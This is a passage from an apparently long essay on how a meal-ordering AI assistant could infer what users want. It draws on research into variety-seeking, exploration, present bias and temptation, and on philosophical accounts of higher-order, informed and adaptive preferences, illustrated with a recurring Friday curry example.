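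Ratner and colleagues report that people switched away from their favourites without having grown tired of them, so satiation does not justify these switches. Looking back, people judged varied sequences more favourably, even though they had enjoyed them less at the time. An assistant that asks at the end of the month whether the user liked the variety may therefore get a different answer from one that asks for a rating after each meal.

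People can tire of a song if they hear it often enough. In another of the experiments by Ratner and colleagues, people heard 45 seconds of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession, and by the sixth time they were enjoying it noticeably less. *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011) showed how much timing matters. In that study, 106 people heard either their favourite song nine times or a nine-song mixture of their top three. They preferred the mixture when the songs played back to back, but preferred the favourite when there was a one-minute break between songs.

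In a later experiment, Galak and colleagues had 138 students put together a slideshow of beach photographs. Students who chose all the photographs in advance picked about the same amount of variety whether the photographs would appear back to back or up to 90 seconds apart. Those who chose each photograph just before seeing it picked less variety as the gaps grew longer, and they enjoyed the slideshow more than those who chose in advance. This suggests that people judge their appetite for repetition better in the moment than in advance. However, the gaps were short and the pleasures mild, so the experiment does not show how long people need before they want the same meal again.

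O'Brien (2019), in *Enjoy It Again*, found that people underestimate how much they will enjoy repeating an experience, even when they have just had it. In the first three of his seven studies (3,356 people in total), participants visited a museum exhibition, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again and enjoyed it more than the first group had predicted. Visitors who went round the exhibition twice enjoyed both visits equally, according to Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy*.

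In one of O'Brien's studies, participants watched a short virtual walking tour of a city, then chose whether to watch it again or see a different city. Ninety-two percent chose a new city, and most were willing to give up part of their payment for it, 12% on average. In two studies of such choices, people enjoyed the repeat at least as much as the new option.

O'Brien's result favours repetition, so it is a reason for an assistant to offer the usual order even to users who say they are bored with it. But it applies less clearly to food, because the main reason he found was that people notice new things the second time, and a museum has more left to discover than a bowl of curry. His participants were also repeating something they had done once, not sixteen times. In The Citizen's *You're more likely to enjoy something the second time around, study finds*, O'Brien says that the new option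 is often better, but that people overlook how good and how cheap a repeat can be.

### What trying somewhere new is worth

Curiosity differs from a taste for variety because its benefits can last. If a user tries a new restaurant and likes it better than their usual one, they can go back every week. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* uses restaurants to explain the trade-off involved. People who always return to their favourite may miss a better one, but people who keep experimenting give up meals they know they would enjoy.

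Suppose the curry is worth 10 units, and a new restaurant has a 30% chance of being worth 12 and a 70% chance of being worth 7. The first visit gives 8.5 units on average, 1.5 less than the curry. But there is a 30% chance of gaining 2 units on every later Friday, which is worth 0.6 a week on average. Trying the restaurant is therefore better if the user will order on at least three more Fridays after that, while the curry is better for someone who is moving away next week.

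In the 1970s, the physicist Richard Feynman worked out a solution to a version of this problem. Christian et al. (2026), in *Resolving Feynman's Restaurant Problem*, deciphered his notes and proved that the solution was optimal. A diner should keep trying new dishes until the best one so far is good enough, and should lower that standard as fewer meals remain. In an experiment, 2,520 people followed a simpler version of the rule, lowering their standard steadily, and did almost as well as the optimal strategy. They tended to explore somewhat more than the simpler rule predicts.

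In Feynman's problem, the best policy is to settle on one dish for good. Christian points out in *How Math Can Help You Order Dinner* that this ignores boredom, and that a real diner might have their favourite every other time and try new dishes in between. An assistant that followed this policy would stop suggesting new dishes too early for users who tire of their favourites.

In a 2019 PNAS article, Schulz and colleagues concluded from the orders of 195,333 food delivery customers that people partly direct their exploration towards options they are uncertain about, and use what they know of similar restaurants to guess how good a new one will be. According to *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, these customers placed 1,613,968 orders with the delivery company Deliveroo in February and March 2018, from 30,552 restaurants in 197 cities. That is about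 eight orders per person in two months, close to the Friday user's rate.

*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports an experiment in which people chose which of two tables to learn more about. Uncertainty predicted their exploratory choices better than the rival explanations did. For a delivery customer, a restaurant with 4.5 stars from six reviews is more uncertain than one with 4.5 stars from six hundred. If a user who usually orders curry tries the less-reviewed place instead, the assistant should not immediately conclude that they no longer like curry. They may only want to find out what the new place is like. Whether they order from it again will be better evidence of their preferences than the first order.

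Most experiments will probably fail when a person already has a good favourite. Most of the commuters who changed their journey during the Underground strike went back to their old route afterwards. But trying new places can still be worthwhile, because a bad dinner spoils one evening, while a better restaurant could improve many Fridays.

### When repetition suits people and when it does not

Whether people want variety or the usual depends on the situation. The usual is more likely to be right when enough time has passed for enjoyment to recover, when the user likes it much more than the next-best option, and when they have already tried the main alternatives. Galak and colleagues add that someone who has coffee every morning is unlikely to want tea just for variety, because a strong preference or habit can outweigh a little satiation.

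A different dish is more likely to be the right choice when the user has had the same dish, or one much like it, in the last day or two, or when they like their second choice nearly as much as their first. It also makes sense when they know little about the alternatives and will have many more meals at which to use what they learn. A change in circumstances can matter more than any of these factors. For example, a user with a sore throat may not want curry, no matter how long ago they last had it.

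An assistant can therefore need to treat the same person differently at different meals. If the user orders from the curry house only on Fridays, the assistant can reasonably suggest the curry first and mention a new restaurant now and then. If they also order lunch every working day, yesterday's lunch would be a worse suggestion, even if it is their favourite.

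## Impulse and regret in present wants

A user may want a different dinner on Friday from the one they planned on Monday because they have a cold, they recently had curry, or a new restaurant has opened. Sometimes, though, the only change is that dinner is now close. The user means all week to have a salad, orders curry at six on Friday, and on Saturday wishes they had kept to the plan. Economists attribute this pattern to present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate.

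### How a plan reverses

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, describe present bias with a formula that many economists use:

value = u(0) + β × [δ × u(1) + δ² × u(2) + …]

Here u(0) is what a person enjoys or suffers immediately, u(1) is what they enjoy or suffer one period later, and so on. δ lowers the weight of an outcome a little further with each period of delay, while β lowers the weight of everything that isn't immediate by the same proportion. Someone with a β of 1 has no present bias.

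Suppose a user has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1. The curry gives them 6 units of enjoyment when they eat it, but they lose 5 later because they sleep badly and have spent money they meant to save. The salad gives 2 units and has no later downside.

| When the user chooses | Curry | Salad |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, for Friday | 0.7 × (6 − 5) = 0.7 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 |
| Friday, for now | 6 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5 | 2 |

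On Monday, both the pleasure and the downside of the curry lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally and the salad has the higher value. On Friday, β shrinks only the downside, and the curry has the higher value. Anyone with these tastes and a β below 0.8 would show the same reversal.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a gym membership to illustrate three ways people deal with such reversals. Joining and exercising look worthwhile in advance, but once the person has joined, the effort seems to outweigh the benefit. A resolute person exercises anyway. A naive person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Similarly, a sophisticated user might ask an assistant on Monday to order Friday's salad, while a naive user would see no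 need.

### What people order in advance and on the spot

Read and van Leeuwen tested for reversals by offering free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. The employees chose a snack to receive a week later, either fruit (an apple or a banana) or something less healthy, such as a Mars bar or crisps. When the week was up, the researchers let them choose again from the full range.

About half the employees chose an unhealthy snack in advance, and about 83% did on the spot. Of the 99 who had chosen fruit, about 70 switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. If people had simply been unsure what they wanted, more of them should have switched to fruit.

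The researchers also varied hunger by visiting either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Among people due to get their snack in the late afternoon, 78% of those who chose while hungry picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just had lunch. People seem to expect their appetite next week to match their current one, so an assistant that asks at dinner time what a user wants next Friday may mostly learn what they want tonight. But a failure to foresee hunger can't explain the whole reversal. Among people who were hungry on both occasions, the share choosing unhealthy snacks still rose from 78% to about 92%.

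In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) found a similar shift with groceries. They ran a free delivery service for 389 shoppers in Chicago and Los Angeles, who did not know they were in an experiment. Customers ordered a week ahead from a list of 20 foods. When the delivery arrived, the driver unexpectedly offered to exchange up to four items. Forty-six percent exchanged at least one, and on average the new baskets held fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories.

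Before later deliveries, customers could give up the chance to make exchanges, and 53% did. The share was 44% among those who had changed their first order and 60% among those who had not. The people with most to gain from a commitment may be the least aware that they need it. Offering the commitment also had no detectable effect on what customers ended up with. An assistant that lets users commit to a salad in advance might therefore attract mainly people who would have eaten it anyway.

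The effect looks much smaller in ordinary purchases. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010), in *I’ll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, examined over a million orders that customers of a North American online grocer placed one to five days before delivery. They compared orders from the same customer, so differences between planners and impulsive shoppers could not produce the result. Customers spent about 2% less for each extra day between order and delivery. Between two and five days, each extra day also raised the share of fresh food by 0.24 percentage points, or about 37 cents on an average order of $155, and lowered the share of treats by 0.04 points.

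Orders for the next day did not fit the trend. They were about as healthy as orders placed two days ahead, perhaps because people shopping for tomorrow have particular meals in mind. Milkman and colleagues also note that they cannot establish what causes the trend, since people may plan several days ahead in the same circumstances in which they eat well.

*Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating* (VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein, 2016) describes a randomised trial in which some office workers had to order lunch in the morning and others could order nearer to lunchtime. The early orders averaged 568 calories and the later ones 598, but the difference was only marginally significant. In another randomised trial, students who ordered before a morning class chose lunches averaging 890 calories, against 999 for those who ordered after it. Carnegie Mellon University reports that people were equally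 satisfied with meals ordered early and meals ordered on the spot, which counts against the worry that ordering early leaves people with a lunch they no longer want.

One experiment found no reversal in the meal as a whole. Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, had 73 students at a Bavarian canteen choose lunches from the full menu, both for the same day and for a week later. When choosing for the same day, the students moved towards less healthy main dishes but healthier desserts, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. An assistant that tracked only main courses would have recorded a lapse that did not appear in the meal as a whole. The balancing came from students who later chose to bind themselves to their advance orders. The others showed present bias within single categories of food, which fits Sadoff and colleagues' finding that people with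 smaller reversals are more willing to commit.

The experiments make it likely that many people choose less healthy food when they are about to eat it, though the size of the effect varies greatly between a free snack and a week's shopping. But people who choose in advance can misjudge what they will enjoy, even when their plan is good for their health. The students who planned three weeks of snacks at once chose more variety than they later wanted.

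### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how an online platform can make its users worse off while trying to please them. It compares the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host cannot tell whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love crisps or may be hoping that somebody will take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without hesitation. Like the host, the platform observes only how much people consume.

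In their model, a user goes through a series of items, such as videos. An impulsive self responds only to the item at hand. If the item appeals to it, the user carries on to the next one, whatever the reflective self would prefer. When the item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self, the reflective self decides whether to stop. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it takes into account that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long. The outcome depends on three quantities:

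- p is the chance that an item draws the impulsive self on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still has something to gain from another.
- v/W is the value ratio, where v is the average value of an item to the reflective self and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Above 1, an item is worth the time.

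A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is still interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs the user W. So, for a typical visit:

items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p × W/(1 − p)

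If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8.

| p | Items consumed | Benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

As the content becomes more moreish, the user consumes more and benefits less, until they suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who delete the account they have been using most. But the user would also consume seven items, with a benefit of 3.5, if p were zero and q rose to about 0.86, because the content would stay worthwhile for longer. A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot distinguish these two cases.

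A platform should not remove everything that appeals to impulse. If the content that most tempts people to keep consuming is also more valuable to them, making content somewhat more tempting can increase the benefit, up to a point. The platform's best policy is to work out which content people keep consuming even though they get little value from it.

Gopuff's scrolling feed of products closely fits the model. The Friday curry fits less well, because the user usually stops after one order. Like the host, though, the assistant can't tell from sixteen empty curry boxes whether the user is glad that it keeps offering more.

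All these figures for benefit depend on the stipulation that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. Kleinberg and colleagues treat them as the person's "actual" preferences, which makes every item in the second phase a loss. Sadoff and colleagues describe the general practice of favoring long-run preferences as "simply tradition", and whether those preferences deserve priority is an ethical question. Their own estimates are a reason for some caution. When they valued each basket using only the foods that a customer had treated the same way on both occasions, they found that the exchanges at the door had made only half of the customers who changed their orders worse off.

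### Offers that tempt

The two-self model is about how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which option they pick. Each option has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest score:

score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

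where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. The options include whatever the user could have without the platform's help. Suppose λ is 0.4 and there is a frozen pizza at home.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 3 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Vegetable noodles | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Frozen pizza | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Lentil soup | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |

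If the assistant offers only the lentil soup, the most enriching option, the user eats the pizza instead. If it offers only the noodles, the user takes them. If it also offers the curry, the user takes that and is worse off than with the noodles. The best suggestion is therefore the noodles alone, although they are neither the most enriching option nor the most tempting.

Anwar and colleagues give an example of what can happen when a choice doesn't account for temptation. When Netflix still sent DVDs by post, one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. Under the model, if a student is putting off revision, almost anything an entertainment platform offers will be worse than revising, so the platform should suggest something dull or nothing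 at all.

The researchers estimate enrichment by comparing choices with ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. So if a user keeps ordering the curry but rates the noodles higher, the software attributes the difference to temptation. In simulations and in tests on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, their recommender did better than methods that took choices at face value or recommended only the most enriching items.

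The assumption about ratings is plausible, but whether it holds may depend on when users give them. Someone who rates a curry while still eating it could be reporting how tempting it is. The model also removes an item once the user has chosen it, which makes sense for films, but an assistant that suggests dinner would have to allow for repeats and the boredom they cause.

### Working back from choices to preferences

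Software can also allow for bias when it infers preferences from behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that considers many possible kinds of person, each with particular tastes, beliefs, present bias and tendency to act at random. For each kind, it calculates how likely such a person would be to do what the observed person did. It then applies Bayes' rule:

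P(kind of person | actions) ∝ P(actions | kind of person) × P(kind of person)

The kinds of person who would probably have acted this way become more probable, and the rest become less so.

In their main example, someone sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, comes to a doughnut shop and goes in. The shop has another branch nearer the start. Someone who had wanted a doughnut all along would have gone to that branch, and someone who preferred the café strongly enough would have kept walking. So, if the walker knows the area, the program infers that they either act very erratically or prefer the café and failed to foresee the temptation. A different walker takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, as someone who knew their own weakness might.

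Evans and colleagues then gave the program three walks by one person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that this person preferred the café. A version that did not account for present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as a random error. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café.

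Both figures are close to a coin toss, so the example is better evidence that counting choices can mislead than that software can recover true preferences. The program also relied on the routes, whereas an order history records only the final choices. A record of a user browsing salads for five minutes before ordering the curry would give an assistant something more like a route.

An assistant could not tell from even a perfect record of Friday orders whether a user has present bias. The user with a β of 0.7 values the curry at 2.5 on Friday, because it brings a benefit of 6 now and a loss of 5 later (6 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5). A user with no present bias would also value it at 2.5 if the later loss were 3.5. The two would behave identically every Friday. But on Monday the first would plan to have the salad and the second the curry, so only the first breaks a plan by ordering the curry on Friday.

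Knowing the user's β would not settle the matter either. With β fixed at 0.7, a curry that gives 3.2 now and takes away 1 later is also worth 2.5 on Friday, and this user would have planned to have it. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that different preferences can produce the same behaviour when a person does not discount the future at a steady rate. Software can't always tell these preferences apart, even with unlimited data and the correct model of how the person discounts. In nearly all the situations Skalse and Abate model, this ambiguity prevents the software from identifying what would be best for the person under steady discounting.

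More varied evidence or stronger assumptions can narrow the possibilities. In the curry example, a choice made on Monday would distinguish the users. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains how economists can detect present bias in observed choices if they restrict how people's utilities may vary, which makes reversals visible. The reliability of the result then depends on how accurate those restrictions are.

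Someone new to a delivery app may also order badly out of inexperience rather than impulse. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the preferences of a person who is still learning to choose well. It guarantees good inferences in some settings and proves that no such guarantee is possible in others.

### Lapses that become routines

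A habit can be a series of impulses rather than a settled preference. Suppose the user planned to order a salad before each of the sixteen curries. Then each curry was a lapse, and an assistant that offers the usual encourages another. Evans and colleagues mention people who smoke every day while wishing they could quit. A model could predict their smoking very well and still fail to identify what they value.

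A momentary want can also be more reflective than a habitual one. One Friday, the user might stop before tapping the first tile, remember the vegetables in the fridge and decide to cook. If the assistant treated this as a passing mood and sent "Your usual curry?", it would be working against the user's considered preference. Such changes may be uncommon when food is within reach, judging by the five or so people in Amsterdam who gave up an unhealthy snack for fruit, and some of them may simply have felt like eating fruit. But an assistant that dismissed such changes would miss the evenings when a user was trying to break the habit.

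For some users, a routine might be a safeguard. Someone who always orders the same salad, so they don't have to look at the rest of the menu, uses the habit to stick to a plan. If they want the curry one night, that may be the kind of impulse the habit was meant to guard against.

These users could all leave similar order histories, so an assistant needs evidence from outside the moment of ordering, such as what the user chose on Monday or how they felt about the meal on Saturday. Sometimes that evidence will support ordering the curry. A user who picks it on Monday, orders it on Friday and is still glad on Saturday has not lapsed, even if a dietitian would have preferred the salad.

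## Which of a person's conflicting wants should count

Suppose a user types, "Order the curry. I know I should use up the vegetables." They want the curry, but if they thought about it for five minutes, they would rather cook. An assistant that knew this could order the curry, mention the vegetables and then do whatever the user says, or refuse to order. Philosophers and economists disagree about which want matters more, and about whether anyone else is entitled to act on the want that matters more.

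### The right to decide and the case for reflection

One argument for ordering the curry appeals to the user's right to run their own life:

1. Adults are entitled to make their own decisions about matters that mainly affect themselves.
2. Tonight's dinner is such a matter.
3. A clear request expresses the user's decision.
4. The assistant acts on the user's behalf and has no entitlement of its own to decide.

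So the assistant should order the curry, even if it has good evidence that the user would be better off cooking.

This argument does not assume that people choose well, so evidence that they pick less healthy food on the spot doesn't refute it. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) point out in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* that some objections to paternalism rest on the belief that people have a right to make their own choices, even bad ones. However, the argument's third premise can fail, as it does when the user taps the first tile out of habit and requests dumplings without deciding to have them. The argument also covers only requests. If the assistant merely predicts that the user would like a curry, the user hasn't asked for anything, and their right to decide gives the assistant no reason to offer one.

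The argument for following the user's considered preference starts from what an assistant is for:

1. An assistant should help its user get what they want.
2. When the user's wants conflict, it can't serve all of them.
3. Some wants depend on a false belief, a forgotten fact or whatever happens to be on the screen, and would fade if the user thought about them.
4. Wants that survive reflection are a better guide to what matters to the user.

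So the assistant should help the user cook.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one. People can reflect badly, and a user who thinks hard about dinner may come up with what a disapproving relative would say. Even if the premise is true, it only establishes which want is more important to the user, not who may act on it. A friend may be right that you would rather cook, but that doesn't entitle them to cancel your dinner. Someone could therefore accept both arguments and conclude that the assistant may mention the vegetables but should order the curry if the user still asks for it. The arguments conflict only over what the assistant should do after the reminder.

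### Wanting to want the curry

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he called a desire to do something, such as eat a curry, a first-order desire, and a desire to have a certain desire a second-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a certain desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug so that he can understand them, but has no wish to take it. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he wants to feel the craving without acting on it.

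Frankfurt illustrated the difference with addicts. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wants not to be moved by his craving for it, so he can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. A willing addict is delighted with his craving. A "wanton" takes the drug without ever considering whether he wants to be moved by his craving.

The habit of ordering curry every Friday can fit any of these cases. One user orders it as a ritual that marks the end of the week, and would be sorry to lose the appetite for it. On Frankfurt's view, the desire is fully theirs, so the assistant may offer the curry. Another user orders it every week but wishes they didn't want to. A notification reading "Your usual curry?" encourages the desire they disown, so the assistant should stop sending it.

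Most users have probably never thought about whether they want to want curry. They aren't wantons, since they have views about their desires in other parts of life, but Frankfurt's test gives no result for their dinner. The assistant would have to fall back on what they ordinarily want. It could ask how they feel about their Friday habit, but asking might lead them to form an opinion they didn't have before.

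The test has problems even when it gives a result. The Pomona notes question whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants. A user who grew up hearing that rich food is shameful might wish they had no appetite for curry, and might be freer if they ignored that wish and enjoyed their dinner. The notes also question why anyone should stop at the second order, since the user could want to be less strict about wanting to eat well, and then have a view about that. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles focused on which of these attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly, and his concern shifted from which desires are a person's own towards an ideal of psychic health. A user who is torn about dinner may fall short of that ideal, but this is a poor reason to take the decision away from them.

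### What a better-informed self would advise

Other philosophers give authority to informed desires instead of higher ones. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tested a desire by whether it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986, Peter Railton argued that a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and made no errors in reasoning.

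Railton's wording matters because the informed self may have different tastes from the actual self. Someone who had tried every dish in the city might have come to love bitter melon. But when ordering for their actual self, who has never eaten it and has a cold, they would instead choose what suits that person tonight.

"Fully informed" can also mean several things. *On the limits of idealized values* lists types of idealisation that include having all the relevant information, imagining the facts vividly, and reaching the end of a process of reflection. These could lead to different choices of dinner. The facts about cost and waste favour the vegetables, but someone who vividly imagines both meals might prefer the curry.

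Connie Rosati published the best-known objection in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who has absorbed every relevant fact and imagined every possible life might have changed so much that the actual person has no reason to defer to them. Rosati also doubted that one person could hold all this information together. For example, the outlook someone needs to appreciate a hermit's life from the inside may prevent them from appreciating a party-goer's.

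She added that people's ideals about who to be can conflict with their present motives, and that an adviser built from those motives would miss the ideals. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among their motives, so the adviser would take them into account. This answers the objection about ideals, but the adviser could still be a stranger to the person.

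Rosati's objection is weaker for a choice of dinner than for a choice of career, because learning that the spinach won't last until Monday does not turn anyone into a different person. The assistant also doesn't need to simulate an adviser when it can tell the user the fact. If the user reads the reminder and still asks for the curry, their answer is better evidence of their informed preference than a prediction would be. Informed-preference accounts therefore give an assistant a good reason to mention what the user may have overlooked, but a much weaker reason to act on its own guess about how they would respond.

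### When a person's choices conflict

Behavioural welfare economists try to judge what is good for people from their choices, even when those choices are inconsistent. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to do this without asking what a person really wants. They rank option x above option y, and say the person "unambiguously" chooses x over y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, across all the situations that count.

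Suppose the same three dishes are always available, and the app changes which one it puts at the top.

| Dish at the top | What the user orders |
|---|---|
| Curry | Curry |
| Soup | Soup |
| Dumplings | Curry |

The user never orders dumplings, so both the curry and the soup rank above them. Neither the curry nor the soup ranks above the other, because the user has ordered each when the other was available. This would hold even if the user had ordered curry sixteen times and soup once, as long as only the screen had changed. An assistant using this criterion could stop suggesting dumplings, but it would have to ask whether the user wanted curry or soup.

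Bernheim and Rangel call the position on the screen an ancillary condition, a feature of the choice that may affect what people do but not which outcome is better for them. A default option is another. Hunger is different, because it changes what eating the food would be like. To tell the two kinds apart, they consider whether a condition would still matter if somebody else made the decision. The user's cold still affects what eating the meal is like when the assistant places the order, so it belongs to the description of the meal. A user who orders curry when well and soup when ill is therefore consistent, and some of the four exceptions in the Friday record may not be conflicts.

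The ranking can leave some pairs of options unranked, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that it never forms a cycle, so in any finite menu at least one option has nothing ranked above it. They also prove that no other ranking can rule out more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made. Because the ranking avoids overruling choices, it favours neither cooking the vegetables nor ordering curry if the user has sometimes chosen each when the other was available and nothing else was different.

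Bernheim and Rangel think a user cannot settle which of their conflicting wants should count by making another choice, such as telling the assistant to follow their reflective side whenever they are torn. Giving that instruction priority over, say, a request for curry takes a further judgement. If another choice has to justify that judgement, the process has no natural end. Frankfurt's higher-order desires have the same problem.

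Bernheim and Rangel do allow an analyst to discard choices in which the person misunderstood what was on offer. They note that American visitors to Britain are sometimes hurt because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, which doesn't show that they wanted to walk in front of a car. Similarly, if the user says they hadn't noticed the soup whenever it was further down the screen, the assistant can ignore the evenings when they ordered curry. On the remaining evidence, the user prefers the soup to the curry.

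### The inner rational agent

Many economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and tries to identify that agent's preferences. But no psychological theory shows that such an agent exists.

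In their main example, Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently, cream cake or fruit. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect memory, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may still not settle which is better overall. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he makes no mistake by taking it. So removing Joe's errors may not reveal a hidden preference for fruit or for cake.

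Infante and colleagues describe an experiment with coffee mugs that shows the same gap. Students who already owned a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The two figures look inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which one is wrong.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. A household that buys electricity from a more expensive supplier because the tariffs are confusing would surely prefer to pay less. Ordering the same curry from the same restaurant at a higher price would be a similar mistake, and an assistant could point it out without any theory of the user's inner self. Choosing between the curry and the vegetables is more like choosing between the cake and the fruit, where neither option is plainly a mistake.

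This criticism applies less to Bernheim and Rangel than to economists who try to reconstruct hidden preferences. They write that choices may deserve respect simply "because they are choices", whatever lies behind them. Thoma (2021) argues that their framework can survive the criticism if economists rethink why they respect people's choices. The framework is weakest where it discards choices as mistakes. Discarding a choice is safe when the user didn't know that the soup was there, but it becomes risky when an analyst calls the curry a mistake only because the user was hungry and the picture looked good.

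### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden's alternative does not rank outcomes. *Taking psychology seriously* summarises his opportunity criterion as the view that it is in each person's interest to have more opportunity rather than less, whether or not their decisions reveal consistent preferences. On this view, what matters is that the user can choose the curry, the soup or the vegetables and get what they choose. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends putting opportunity ahead of welfare and of particular ingredients of well-being, such as health.

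The view suits personal assistants in one respect, because they act as agents for their users. Infante and colleagues observe that economists usually address their advice to an imaginary planner who looks after everyone. They suggest treating citizens as principals and public decision-makers as their agents. People who know that their choices depend on the setting might still want their agents to respect those choices. Under this view, a personal assistant would order the curry on request, keep the other options easy to find, and not try to change the user's diet.

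Sugden pairs the criterion with an ideal he calls the responsible agent, who treats whatever preferences they act on as their own. Schubert (2015) objects in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that adopting this ideal means dismissing people's wish to constrain themselves. By Sugden's standard, the grocery customers who gave up the chance to exchange items at the door made themselves worse off. An assistant designed only to expand users' opportunities would have no reason to offer a feature that hides takeaway food on request, though some users would be grateful for it.

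Opportunity is also of little help in deciding what to suggest. A phone screen has room for only a few dishes at the top, but every dish on the menu is equally available whatever order the app puts them in. Designers need some other standard for choosing which to show first.

### Contentment with a narrow menu

A user might be happy with the Friday curry, and have no conflicting want, because the app has never shown them much else. Philosophers discuss this worry as the problem of adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster took the idea from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's preference has adjusted to what is available without his noticing. Elster contrasted this with deliberately learning to like what one can have, which he thought much less troubling. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied a similar idea to people in poverty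 or under oppression, who may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting.

The argument for discounting the user's contentment would be that they are satisfied with the curry because they have given up on the alternatives or never considered them. They might have preferred one of the alternatives if it had been available. On this argument, their satisfaction shows that they have adjusted to the menu, so it can't justify keeping the menu narrow.

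This conclusion is right but incomplete, because two different histories can lead to it. A user who has never seen the Ethiopian restaurant lacks information, like the Underground commuters before the strike. The assistant can take their liking for the curry at face value, but it can't infer anything from it about the Ethiopian food. The fox is more like a user who once wanted Italian food, found that nobody would deliver it, and now says that pasta is overrated. Even this user's stated dislike is weak evidence, because it might disappear if an Italian restaurant joined the app.

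But a taste's origin can't be enough to disqualify it. Nearly everyone's favourite foods depend on what their family cooked and what the local shops sold. If adaptation alone made a preference suspect, an assistant would have hardly any left to serve. The stakes are also far lower than in the cases that concerned Sen and Nussbaum. A designer who worries about a narrow routine can show the user other dishes now and then. If the user looks at them and still orders the curry, the designer has much less reason to doubt the preference, whereas withholding the curry would not have removed that doubt.

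### Whether preferences are the right standard

The proposals so far disagree mainly about which preferences or choices to respect. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences should not be the final standard for an assistant at all. Their case has several parts:

- People's preferences derive from their values and reasons. The user wants to cook because they dislike waste and are saving for a holiday, and an assistant that stores only "prefers cooking" loses the part that explains when the preference applies.
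- Some values have no common scale. A person may be unable to say whether a pleasant evening is worth more or less than a good habit, so a single ranking of options would invent an answer.
- Preferences in one setting may not carry over to another. What a user picks from a takeaway menu says little about what they want from their evening as a whole.
- A theory of how to satisfy preferences can't show which of them are worth satisfying, which matters when a preference is cruel or is a product of oppression.

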